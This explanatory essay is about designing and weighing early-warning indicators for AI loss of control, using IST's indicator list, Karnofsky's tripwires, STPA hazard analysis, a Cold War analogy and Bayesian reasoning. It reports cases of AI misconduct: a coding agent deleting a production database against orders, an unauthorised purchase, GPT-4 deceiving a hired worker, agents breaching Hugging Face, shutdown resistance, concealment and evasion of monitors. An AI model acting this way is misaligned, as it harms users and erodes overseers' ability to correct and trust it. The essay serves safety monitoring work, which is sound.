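# Early-warning indicators for AI loss of control: choosing them, weighing them and committing to act on them

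## What loss of control means and what a warning list is for

In AI safety, loss of control means that the people responsible for an AI system can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what it does. Researchers worry mainly about AI agents, which plan and act towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. An early-warning list is meant to help people anticipate loss of control. It specifies in advance which events and measurements should change what people believe about the risk, or what they do about it, so that they don't have to debate the significance of each one from scratch when it occurs.

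*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper for the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), defines loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or revert outcomes that nobody wanted. The definition depends on what the operator can do, not on whether the system causes damage. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware does harm with a system that is following his orders, and IST treats that as malicious use. A system could also escape its operator's control and do nothing harmful for months.

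### Definitions and degrees

Definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss has to be lasting. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that governments initiated at the 2023 Bletchley summit, used a stricter definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

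Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research applied both definitions to a real case, in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it to change nothing. Read literally, the European wording covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the system, but the safety report's wording excludes it because control was easy to regain. Whether loss of control "has already happened" can therefore depend on which definition the speaker is using, so anyone drawing up a warning list should choose one first.

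Anyone making a warning list also has to decide whose behaviour to watch. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, separates active loss of control, in which the AI system undermines human control (deliberately or not), from passive loss, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A model that disables its own shutdown script would be an example of active loss. An example of passive loss would be a firm whose engineers approve an agent's code without reading it, because reading it takes longer than the agent takes to write it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues draw a similar line between losing control *of* AI and losing control *to* it. They illustrate it with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gave up property and free speech step by step to a party many of them had supported, until the system existed mainly to maintain itself.

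Passive loss gets little attention in either framework. IST defines its indicators as seven kinds of AI system behaviour, and Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature. Yet passive loss can happen without any AI system misbehaving, so a list made up only of misbehaviour could miss it. The evidence would be in records of what people do, such as how long reviewers spend on an agent's work and how often they reject it.

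Stix and colleagues sorted loss of control by degree. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price in dollars. They used the price as a proxy for both severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

The mildest degree is deviation, which means some harm that people can contain cheaply. Examples include the wiped database and a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without its user's consent, when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The researchers cap the damage from a deviation at about $1.4 billion, based on the US government's 2011 threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

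Bounded loss of control lies above the ceiling. The damage is great, and containment is difficult but possible. In one scenario, "CyberChain Reaction", an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure. Hospitals and ports slow down, the AI resists as people pull the systems offline, and recovery takes a long time. Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone; the standard example is human extinction. Of the 12 priced scenarios, eight were bounded, four were strict and none were deviations. Stix and colleagues conclude that deviations should not count as loss of control.

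The categories are useful, but there is little evidence for where their boundaries lie. The researchers used the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so their two-dimensional chart holds only one number per scenario. Small incidents are probably missing because people see little need to write scenarios about events such as a deleted database.

Their better argument for the cut-off is that if every slip counts as loss of control, people will come to dismiss the whole idea as speculation. They also concede that some deviations may be early signs of something much larger, and that control may be lost so gradually that nobody can say when it happened. These two points matter more to a warning list than the cut-off does. Most of what a list can record will be deviations, whether or not they count as loss of control.

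### Indicators, indications and tripwires

The method behind such lists comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts developed "indications and warning" to anticipate missile launches, troop deployments and build-ups of equipment. They worked out what an enemy would do before attacking, then watched for it. By 1959 the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* had published an article called "The Monitoring of War Indicators". Sixty years later a NATO research centre published a version for cyber incidents. IST adapted that vocabulary to AI after members of its working group, drawn from AI companies, safety organisations and universities, asked whether warning shots for loss of control already existed and how anyone would recognise one.

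An *indicator* is an event or measurement that someone has named in advance as a possible sign of movement toward loss of control. An *indication* is a documented case of an indicator. For example, "an agent obtains credentials that its operator did not give it" is an indicator, and a log showing that a particular agent did so last Tuesday is an indication.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count both laboratory results and incidents in the wild as indications, so indications are fairly easy to find. In February 2026 they reported examples for all seven of their indicators, but also wrote that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control did not yet exist. These statements can both be true, because an indication establishes that a behaviour occurred but not how much that behaviour reveals about control.

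A *tripwire* is an indicator with a stated threshold and a prescribed response to crossing it. The example about credentials becomes a tripwire once a developer adds: "if this happens even once, we suspend every copy of the agent until we know how." IST's warning levels are not tripwires, because they have descriptions but no prescribed responses. They run from 0 (no indications anywhere) through 2 (isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same indicator) to 5 (control mechanisms fundamentally compromised).

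A *warning shot* is a limited harmful event that reveals a larger danger before the larger harm occurs. It has to do some harm, whereas an indicator may be harmless. People can also recognise a warning shot that no one had put on a list.

The military analogy is weaker than the shared vocabulary suggests. The US military defines an indicator as something that reflects the "intention or capability of an adversary". Cold War analysts knew who the adversary was and roughly what an attack would look like, and they had earlier wars to study. Nobody has yet seen an AI system reach bounded loss of control, so nobody can check which signs come before it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that "unknown unknowns" dominate this risk.

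### Changing beliefs and triggering action

People can use a warning list to change beliefs or to trigger action, and an event that is excellent for one purpose can be useless for the other.

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would avert a loss *L* that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. The precaution is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. An event changes the decision only if it moves *p* from one side of *C*/*L* to the other.

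Tkeshelashvili and colleagues in effect propose such a threshold when they argue that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. If an official accepts that figure, an event that raises her estimate from 0.1% to 1% should not change her decision, even though it multiplies the estimate by ten. An event that raises it from 4% to 6% is weaker evidence but should change policy because it crosses the threshold. Less burdensome precautions have lower thresholds, so the same event can justify tightening an agent's permissions without justifying a halt to its training.

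Evidence that control mechanisms had failed outright would convince almost anyone, but it would come too late to be a useful trigger. By level 4 on IST's scale, developers may already have deployed the systems widely, and at the most serious levels the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment.

We may learn little from an event that everybody expected and still need to act on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Someone who trusts that trend learns almost nothing when an agent first completes a week-long task. But that may be the right day to start requiring human sign-off partway through, because the agent can now get much further before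 anybody looks. A warning list should show whether each entry is there to inform us or to trigger action.

### What the expert assessments conclude about current systems

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, still sets a high bar for loss of control. In the paraphrase by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, loss of control means that at least one system operates beyond anyone's control, and regaining control can be expensive or even impossible. The report found that AI systems show early signs of some relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable loss of control, according to a September summary in The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". Computer Weekly reported the same finding, with the caveat that there was too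 little evidence to determine when or how systems would pass the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected, so the verdict that capabilities are "not at levels that could enable a loss of control" is partly limited to what existing tests can detect.

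The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was blunter in its Preliminary Report of July 2026, which described reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems as lacking and found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. On 21 September, the panel released a brief on the breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under evaluation. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), named three conditions that could lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one the system's developers did not intend), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

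How far this departs from the February judgement depends a good deal on definitions. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer an autonomous system, hold it within limits or stop it. That is close to the European wording and easier to meet than the safety report's definition. People did stop the incident, so it was not loss of control by the February standard. The panel itself found that the risk factors had combined, which is a weaker claim than that control was lost. It does not predict severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat that uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

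The view of capability does look new. In February the experts judged the relevant capabilities insufficient, but in September the panel counted capability as present, at least for a goal the size of breaking into one company. That is still far short of the capability to withstand a determined attempt to shut a system down.

The panel also gives two readings of the incident. The default reading is that people neglected basic cybersecurity while safeguards fell behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents their own goals, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. A warning list needs different indicators for each, because better network security would solve much of the first problem but not the second.

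The two assessments are not fully independent, as Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, so agreement between them does not amount to two separate confirmations. Opinion elsewhere varies widely. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in September that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards. The Korea Times, which reported his warning, found no widely accepted estimate of how soon an AI catastrophe might come and no consensus on how likely one is. An official with a 5% threshold therefore has no agreed estimate to compare it with.

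## Drawing up the list of candidate events

Once the makers of a warning list have chosen a definition of loss of control, they should write down the specific outcome they want warning of and by when it might happen. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) narrows the outcome to one setting, an AI company whose agents write and change the company's code. By the paper's definition, the company has lost control when its people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to its code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment process in time to prevent serious harm. Engineers who need a week to undo a change that does serious harm within a day have therefore lost control of it, even if they eventually undo it.

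The list also needs an end date, such as the end of 2028. Without one, nobody can ever say that a predicted event failed to happen.

### From an outcome to a checkable sign

The next step is to work backwards from the outcome. In the coding example, control could fail because an agent gets round its restrictions. It could also fail because the order to stop an agent arrives after the damage is done, or because the reviewers have got used to approving whatever the agents submit and nobody gives the order.

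Something observable probably comes before each of these. An agent that gets round its restrictions is likely to obtain access nobody gave it. Stop orders will come too late if an alert takes half an hour to reach a person and the agent needs only five minutes to act. Reviewers will start approving code without checking it once there is far more than they can read. Of these warning signs, only the unauthorised access is misbehaviour by an AI system.

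Then comes the wording. Two observers with the same evidence should agree on whether the event has happened, and "AI becomes deceptive" fails that test. In their list for IST, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs in people, through misrepresentation or "strategic omission of key information". That is better, but observers could still argue for weeks about what counts as systematic or strategic. A checkable version might read:

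> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, a developer, government institute or outside evaluator publishes the log of a session in which an AI agent, in ordinary use, falsely told its user that it had or had not done something, even though output it had already received in that session showed the truth.

This means comparing two parts of a log instead of judging the agent's intentions. It also makes clear whether past cases count. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers at the Alignment Research Center watched the model hire a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep bots out) and tell him that it had a vision impairment. That case would not count, because it happened in a test and the worker was not the model's user.

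The coding agent that wiped a production database in 2025 is harder to classify. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it also created over 4,000 fake user records and wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the data. Neither act meets the wording above, so the case counts only if the log also shows the agent denying the deletion. The claim about restoring the data may have been an honest mistake. Anyone who thinks fake records ought to count should add an entry for them now, rather than argue about the meaning of "deceptive" after the next case.

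A precise entry covers only part of the worry behind it, so one worry usually needs several entries. Each entry also needs a named source of evidence. If that source is published logs and nobody publishes any in 2027, the answer should be recorded as "unknown" rather than "no". When a behaviour is already common, one more case tells us very little, so the entry should specify a rate, such as more than one session in 10,000 in a random sample.

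### What a system can do and what it does

Threat modelling is one way to find candidates. The analyst starts with a catastrophe and asks what an AI system would have to be able to do to cause it, or to help somebody cause it. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, used this approach to look for capabilities that could trigger if-then commitments, promises to have certain safeguards in place once a model can do a certain thing. Some AI companies had already published thresholds of this kind, but with little explanation of how they had chosen them. Karnofsky published his criteria:

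1. There is a plausible account of how a widely deployed model with the capability would endanger society.
2. Getting the risk down to a low level could take difficult safeguards. (If the safeguards are cheap and quick, developers should just adopt them.)
3. Without those safeguards the damage could be very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
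4. The description is specific enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in practice run.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion rules out many candidate events, because Karnofsky counts only the damage that remains after people have had a chance to react. It might rule out AI-assisted fraud, since banks would probably spend more on detecting it after the first incidents, before the losses became overwhelming.

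Six capabilities remained on the list. Two are advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon, and helping a moderately resourced state build far more damaging ones. Another two are raising such a state's cyber operations to the level of the top intelligence services, and dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software vulnerabilities. The last two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and automating or dramatically accelerating AI research.

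Karnofsky arrived at these by talking with AI company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject experts, then making rough damage estimates and revising the list over several drafts. He presented the result as an early proposal. None of the threat models behind it had yet been developed into an in-depth public report, and he thought the case for very high damage was weaker for the two cyber entries. He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Commitments built on such a list would bind those companies, so his interest in them is a reason for other people to repeat the exercise.

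The list has a large gap when applied to loss of control, because every entry is a capability, and a perfectly obedient model could have all six. Four of them mainly concern what people might do with a model. The entry on AI research bears most directly on control, because Karnofsky thinks that very fast automated research could raise the risk of models developing dangerous goals. Persuasion is also relevant, since a model might persuade employees to help it get around safeguards. But "evasion of oversight", which a reader worried about control would probably look for first, appears only in a closing list of further possibilities.

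IST's list has the opposite emphasis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues drew on four closed-door meetings between April and October 2025, interviews with AI researchers and engineers, and two tabletop exercises in which participants played through an AI crisis. They came out with seven patterns of behaviour:

- scheming: covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to pursue the right ones
- manipulation: finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight
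- deception: systematically giving people false beliefs
- self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, tools or human help beyond what the operator allowed
- goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing an unintended goal that happened to give good results in training
- model and behaviour drift: gradually losing good behaviour over successive rounds of deployment

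Some of these are much easier to check than others. For resource acquisition, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for unexpected network connections and unusual permission requests, which show up in ordinary security logs. For scheming, they suggest looking for missing or inconsistent records of the model's reasoning, which a logging fault could also produce.

The categories also overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss the database incident together with GPT-4's vision-impairment story, and classify the behaviour as deception, self-preservation and scheming. They treat three indicators in a single case as one sign of their second-highest warning level, so the same incident might rate as less serious on a list with fewer overlaps.

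Expert meetings are better at collecting what specialists have already seen or long expected than at finding anything else. IST had examples of all seven behaviours by the time it published, so it is no longer useful to ask whether each one has ever happened.

IST's list covers only the behaviour of AI systems. In a separate box, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that AI failures could go unnoticed for a long time in countries with weak oversight, but no indicator on the list tracks this weakness. Karnofsky's list also leaves it out, so merging the two would give 13 entries, none of which would show that the people in charge had stopped paying attention.

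### Which events come first

Neither list gives an order in which to expect its entries. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method that does. The researcher chooses a future event, asks experts for milestones on the way to it, and then has them draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means, at a minimum, that progress on A allows further progress on B. The milestones with many arrows leading out of them are the "canaries", named after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air.

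Their example is "flexible memory", a system's ability to store knowledge in a form it can retrieve and update in new situations. They argue that a system probably needs it to reinterpret old data, keep learning over time, draw analogies, and plan when rewards come long after actions. An advance in flexible memory would therefore be worth noticing even if it got no publicity.

Cremer and Whittlestone also sensibly advise interviewing experts only about what they know. They would ask machine-learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, rather than for the milestones on the way to human-level AI, and ask psychologists which human abilities machines still lack. Overcoming a limitation that someone runs into every week can then become a milestone.

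A map for loss of control might start from an agent running copies of itself on computers its developer cannot reach. The agent would need to get at the model's files, move them out unnoticed and find computers to run them on. Stolen credentials could help with all three steps, so unauthorised access to credentials would be a canary, whereas paying for rented computers would help only with the last step. Unlike a plain list, the map gives a reason to watch some events more closely than others.

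The map's weak point is its arrows, which record what experts believe about dependencies. Cremer and Whittlestone called their method a prototype and wanted a wider range of experts to check the example. Checking it now would be difficult, because two observers could easily disagree about whether today's systems have flexible memory. Their experts also named reading comprehension and answering questions about pictures as limitations of deep learning. AI systems now do both routinely, but it is hard to say whether progress followed the arrows on the map. A milestone needs wording as precise as any other entry's, so that observers can tell whether it has been reached.

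### The people and procedures around the system

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long known that accidents can happen even when no part breaks. One of their methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem, in which controllers issue commands and rely on feedback about what happened. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to systems that contain AI.

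The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to those losses. She then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. Next she asks how each command could lead to a hazard. It could be missing when it is needed, be given when it isn't needed, come at the wrong moment, or last for the wrong length of time. Finally she looks for reasons any of this might happen.

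In Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a typical AI company, one danger is that the safety team gives the command to shut down an agent after the agent has already produced something harmful. The team may have seen the problem and then waited for approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Both delays can happen without a scheming agent, and both suggest the same indicator, the time between an alert and somebody acting on it.

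Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods, one of which was to look for gaps in the written rules. In the safety frameworks, company reports and laws they examined, they found a named role with authority to expand an AI system's deployment but none with authority to cut it back. They note that companies may have such a person and not have told anyone. An outside observer could turn this gap into the entry "the company cannot name the person who is allowed to pause deployment".

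The other method is to list how working controls can wear down through ordinary use. Permission exceptions pile up. Teams delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Developers deploy a new model while the monitors are still tuned to the old one. Reviewers read the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code, and end up checking only that the two match. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their automated monitoring of agents as running after a session ends, so it may flag a problem only when the code is already in use.

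These findings lead to indicators that the other lists lack. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking how much agent activity the monitors cover, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, the quality of reviews in a sample, and the number and age of exceptions to the restrictions. The drawback is that only the developers have these numbers, and some of the numbers would help an attacker. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

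The evidence behind this approach is still thin. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and have not confirmed that any of these failures occurs in practice. They accept that other analysts would draw the diagram differently, and they used language models to suggest candidate scenarios, which may have skewed what they considered. Their method for finding gradual deterioration assumes that every person and system involved is doing its best, so it would miss an agent deliberately evading its monitors. Barrett and colleagues analysed only one simple control loop, leaving out regulators and groups of interacting agents, and do not guarantee that their analysis is complete. Sean Fillingham worked on both papers, so they are not independent endorsements of the approach.

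| Way of finding candidates | Typical entry | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling (Karnofsky) | A model can guide a non-expert through making a biological weapon | Dangerous abilities, possibly before anyone uses them | Misbehaviour by the system; failing oversight |
| Expert meetings (Tkeshelashvili and colleagues) | An agent obtains access that nobody gave it | Misbehaviour that specialists have seen or expect | Failures of the institutions around the system; dangerous abilities in an obedient model |
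| Milestone maps (Cremer and Whittlestone) | A system acquires flexible memory | Early advances that open the way to many others | Progress by a route that nobody drew; failing oversight, unless somebody adds it |
| Hazard analysis (Barrett and colleagues; Carlucci and colleagues) | The time from alert to intervention doubles | Delays, gaps in authority, overloaded reviewers | Anything outside the diagram; deliberate evasion, where the analyst assumes good faith |

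Hazard analysis looks like the best starting point for a loss-of-control list, because it begins with control itself. The other methods can then add to its diagram. For example, "the agent deceives its reviewer" is one reason a stop order might never come, and an increase in the agent's hacking ability is a reason to doubt that its restrictions still hold. The drawback is that the list gets very long. Carlucci and colleagues' review of the written rules alone found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies, which they deliberately did not rank. Interviews in which forecasters build trees of conditional events can help sort the list.

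### Signs with innocent explanations

Even a list made with all this care can be bad. From 1981 to 1989, the foreign intelligence services of the Soviet Union and East Germany worked on Project RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack"), a system for detecting an impending Western nuclear strike, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. In February 1983 the KGB sent its London office a top-secret telegram with instructions on what to report. Oleg Gordievsky, a double agent, later published the telegram in full, according to Unredacted (2014), the National Security Archive's blog.

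The KGB used quite a respectable method in *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984). It started from the outcome and worked out what Western governments would have to do first, such as reach a decision, consult allies and move their leaders to safety. Under each step it listed signs that a person on the spot could see, including a large number of official cars in the White House car park, officials working in the evenings and on Sundays, politicians coming home early from holiday, and several important guests leaving a dinner at the same time. The list of signs eventually reached 292 entries, by the Wilson Center's count.

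Two observers could agree on nearly all of these signs. But a budget crisis, a hostage-taking or the death of a foreign leader could fill the same car park. The KGB had listed the visible effects of an urgent decision in Washington, and very few such decisions are about starting a nuclear war. At the other extreme, the catalogue includes the order to launch the missiles, which has no innocent explanation but leaves almost no time to respond.

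The KGB sometimes allowed for ordinary causes. One entry, on unusual activity among NATO's military staffs, excludes activity that is part of a large exercise. But another counts troops held at increased readiness "under the pretext to conduct exercises", and an officer who takes that entry seriously can no longer accept a real exercise as an innocent explanation. NATO held a nuclear exercise, Able Archer, in November 1983. The Wilson Center reports that some people consider it the most dangerous event of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, while others see it as much less dramatic. The newly released East German files do not settle the question, because most of them do not discuss the exercise.

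Another problem with sharing the list is that services watching for the same signs for the same reasons will tend to agree, so their agreement is worth little as confirmation. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) summarises five days of consultations on RYaN that the Stasi, East Germany's security service, held with KGB experts in August 1984. Nine days after the consultations ended, a Stasi general circulated the KGB catalogue as a basis for revising the Stasi's own.

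The catalogue omits what else could cause each sign and how often it occurs anyway. One entry is more cars than usual outside government buildings, which an officer can't recognise without knowing how many are there on an ordinary evening. The unusual permission requests on IST's list need the same context. A badly configured tool can generate them as easily as an agent seeking power, so whoever adds that entry should find out how many such requests arrive in a normal week.

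## Telling diagnostic events from alarming ones

A diagnostic event is much more likely if control is failing than if it is not, while an alarming event frightens people, whatever it shows about the risk. Some events are both, but many frightening events would be almost as likely if control were sound. For example, the number of permission requests in a normal week shows how common they are when nothing is wrong. To judge whether they are a useful sign, we also need to estimate how common they would be if control were failing.

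### The likelihood ratio

The data scientist Allen Downey, in *Absence of Evidence*, uses the Bayesian definition of evidence. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it would be more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternative. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

> likelihood ratio = probability of the event if control is failing ÷ probability of the event if control is not failing

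Bayes' rule then gives the size of the change in belief, and is simplest to write in odds. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or one chance that control is failing against nine that it isn't.

> odds after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer's control over its agents is failing. She is watching for two events in the coming year. The first is a model resisting shutdown in a staged test. She thinks this is very likely if control is failing, but also quite likely if it isn't, because testers design such scenarios to provoke resistance. The second is a model concealing something from its developer and continuing to do so after the developer retrains it to stop. She thinks she would probably not see this even if control were failing, but would hardly ever see it otherwise. The probabilities in this table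 are invented.

| Event | Probability if control is failing | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate if the event happens | Her estimate if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to shutdown in a staged test | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Concealment that survives retraining | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 62.5% | 7.4% |

For the shutdown test, the new odds are 1/9 × 1.19, or 0.132. Odds of *o* correspond to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*), so her estimate rises from 10% to 11.7%. For concealment, the new odds are 1/9 × 15, or 1.67, and her estimate rises to 62.5%.

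Concealment that persists through retraining is the diagnostic event. The analyst gives it only a 30% chance of appearing if control is failing, but she would very rarely see it if control were sound. A model that resists being shut down makes a better news story, but it should barely change her estimate of whether control is failing.

### More than two explanations

Both "control is failing" and "control is not failing" cover many different situations. Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), written for CIA analysts, deals with the same problem. Its chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares evidence to a patient's temperature. A fever is good evidence that someone is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because many illnesses cause one.

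Heuer's remedy is a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst works along each row, checking how well that evidence fits each explanation, and removes any evidence that fits them all equally well. Most analysts, he says, instead pick the most likely explanation and collect whatever supports it, without noticing that most of it would support the other explanations too. The US National Academies describe the method as perhaps the best-known structured technique in intelligence analysis. Heuer says it improves the process of analysis but doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

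The UN panel's two readings of the Hugging Face breach could go into such a grid. One is that people neglected basic security, and the other is that training gave the agents goals of their own. The probabilities are again invented.

| Evidence | Agents pursue their own goals and hide it | People neglect security | Control is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent obtains credentials nobody gave it | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
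| An agent edits a log to hide what it did | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| A security alert goes unanswered for a day | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The stolen credentials are 12 times as likely if something is wrong as if control is sound, but they don't help us tell whether the problem is hidden goals or neglect. The edited log favours hidden goals over neglect by 15 to 1, while the unanswered alert favours neglect by 3 to 1. Once we have decided that something is wrong, we should stop counting stolen credentials and start checking the logs.

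The grid works only if it includes the right explanation, and people are bad at noticing when an explanation is missing. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics saw a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of 100 failures belonged under each heading. When the experimenters left out three of the seven headings, the mechanics should have moved all those failures to "other problems", but they moved only about half. Similarly, someone who forgets that a logging fault can produce a gap in an agent's records will underestimate the probability of an innocent gap, which makes the likelihood ratio too high.

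### When the event doesn't happen

The official should also change her estimate if the year ends without either event. The calculation is the same but uses the probability that each event doesn't happen. The probability that a model accepts shutdown is 0.05 if control is failing and 0.20 if it isn't. The ratio is one quarter, so her estimate falls from 10% to 2.7%. If no concealment turns up, the ratio is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.71, and her estimate falls only to 7.4%.

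So if we expect an event whether or not we are heading for loss of control, we learn most when it doesn't happen. This makes the shutdown test a poor alarm but quite a good source of reassurance, and an official who uses it only as an alarm misses most of its value.

Her possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out to the 10% she started with. There is an 81.5% chance that the model resists, which raises her estimate slightly, and an 18.5% chance that it doesn't, which lowers it a lot. With concealment, a 4.8% chance of a large rise balances a 95.2% chance of a small fall. On the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, this rule is called "conservation of expected evidence". It means that nobody can treat both outcomes of a test as signs of danger, so if resistance to shutdown makes us more worried, compliance has to make us less worried.

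If a theory predicts only a small chance of disaster each time, a few uneventful outcomes should reduce confidence in it only slightly. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example from the war in Ukraine. On one theory, each new type of weapon that the West sends carries a 2% chance that Russia will use a tactical nuclear weapon, and on the other the chance is zero. Someone who starts out giving each theory 50% and sees three deliveries pass without incident should still give the first theory 48.5%. Similarly, a few years without an AI catastrophe are weak evidence of safety if the people who warned of one thought it unlikely in any given year.

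A lack of evidence also means less when someone may be hiding it. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, US intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. Heuer advises analysts who are about to write "there is no evidence that" to ask whether they could realistically expect to see evidence if the hypothesis were true. India had a motive to conceal its preparations, so the lack of visible preparations was only weak evidence that it would not test.

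An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model whose developer was losing control of it would often spot the shutdown test and behave well. If that cut its probability of resisting from 0.95 to 0.80, the test would be worthless, because the official would expect resistance equally often whether or not the developer was losing control. If it cut the probability to 0.50, good behaviour should raise her estimate from 10% to about 22%, and open resistance would be mildly reassuring. She therefore has to decide, before she sees the result, how likely a model is to recognise the test, so that she can't pick a figure afterwards to explain the result away.

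### Base rates, related events and vivid stories

People often ignore the base rate, which is how common something is before we count the new evidence. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, another chapter of Heuer's book, gives an example from the Vietnam War. A fighter attacks an American reconnaissance plane at twilight, and the pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian. In tests, he has identified such planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15% are Cambodian. In 100 such encounters, he would correctly identify 12 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones, so the chance that he is right this time is 12 in 29, or 41%.

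The official's 62.5% depends on her starting point in the same way. Persistent concealment is equally strong evidence wherever she starts, but it would have taken her from 1% to 13%, and from 0.1% to only 1.5%, which is well short of a 5% threshold for action.

She can also mistakenly count one event several times. Bayes' rule allows her to multiply the likelihood ratios of separate events only if the events are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that once we know whether control is failing, one event doesn't change the probability of another. Suppose an incident is labeled as deception, self-preservation and scheming, and each label has a ratio of 3. Multiplying the ratios gives 27, which would raise her estimate from 10% to 75%. But if all three labels describe the same act, the combined ratio is still 3 and her estimate should be 25%. IST's indicators overlap, so they have this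 problem. The correct ratio for a second event is its probability if control is failing *and the first event has happened*, divided by its probability if control is sound and the first event has happened.

Heuer similarly notes that many related reports that agree may be worth no more than one. Ten tests of the same model using the same script are closer to one test than to ten. But ten independent pieces of weak evidence, each with the same ratio as the shutdown test, would together raise the official's estimate from 10% to 38%.

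People also make the opposite mistake. In the experiments in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021), participants reacted too little to the number of signals they received. Whoever keeps the list should therefore look for a common cause before multiplying the signs' likelihood ratios, but if she finds no common cause, she shouldn't dismiss many small signs.

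A third mistake is to judge an event by its vividness. Heuer's example is a man who wants to buy a Volvo and overhears a stranger complaining about owning one. The complaint may affect him as much as repair statistics for thousands of cars, although it adds only one car to the sample. Similarly, people are likely to give too much weight to transcripts of a model pleading for its life, compared with a table showing that reviewers now spend half as long on each code change.

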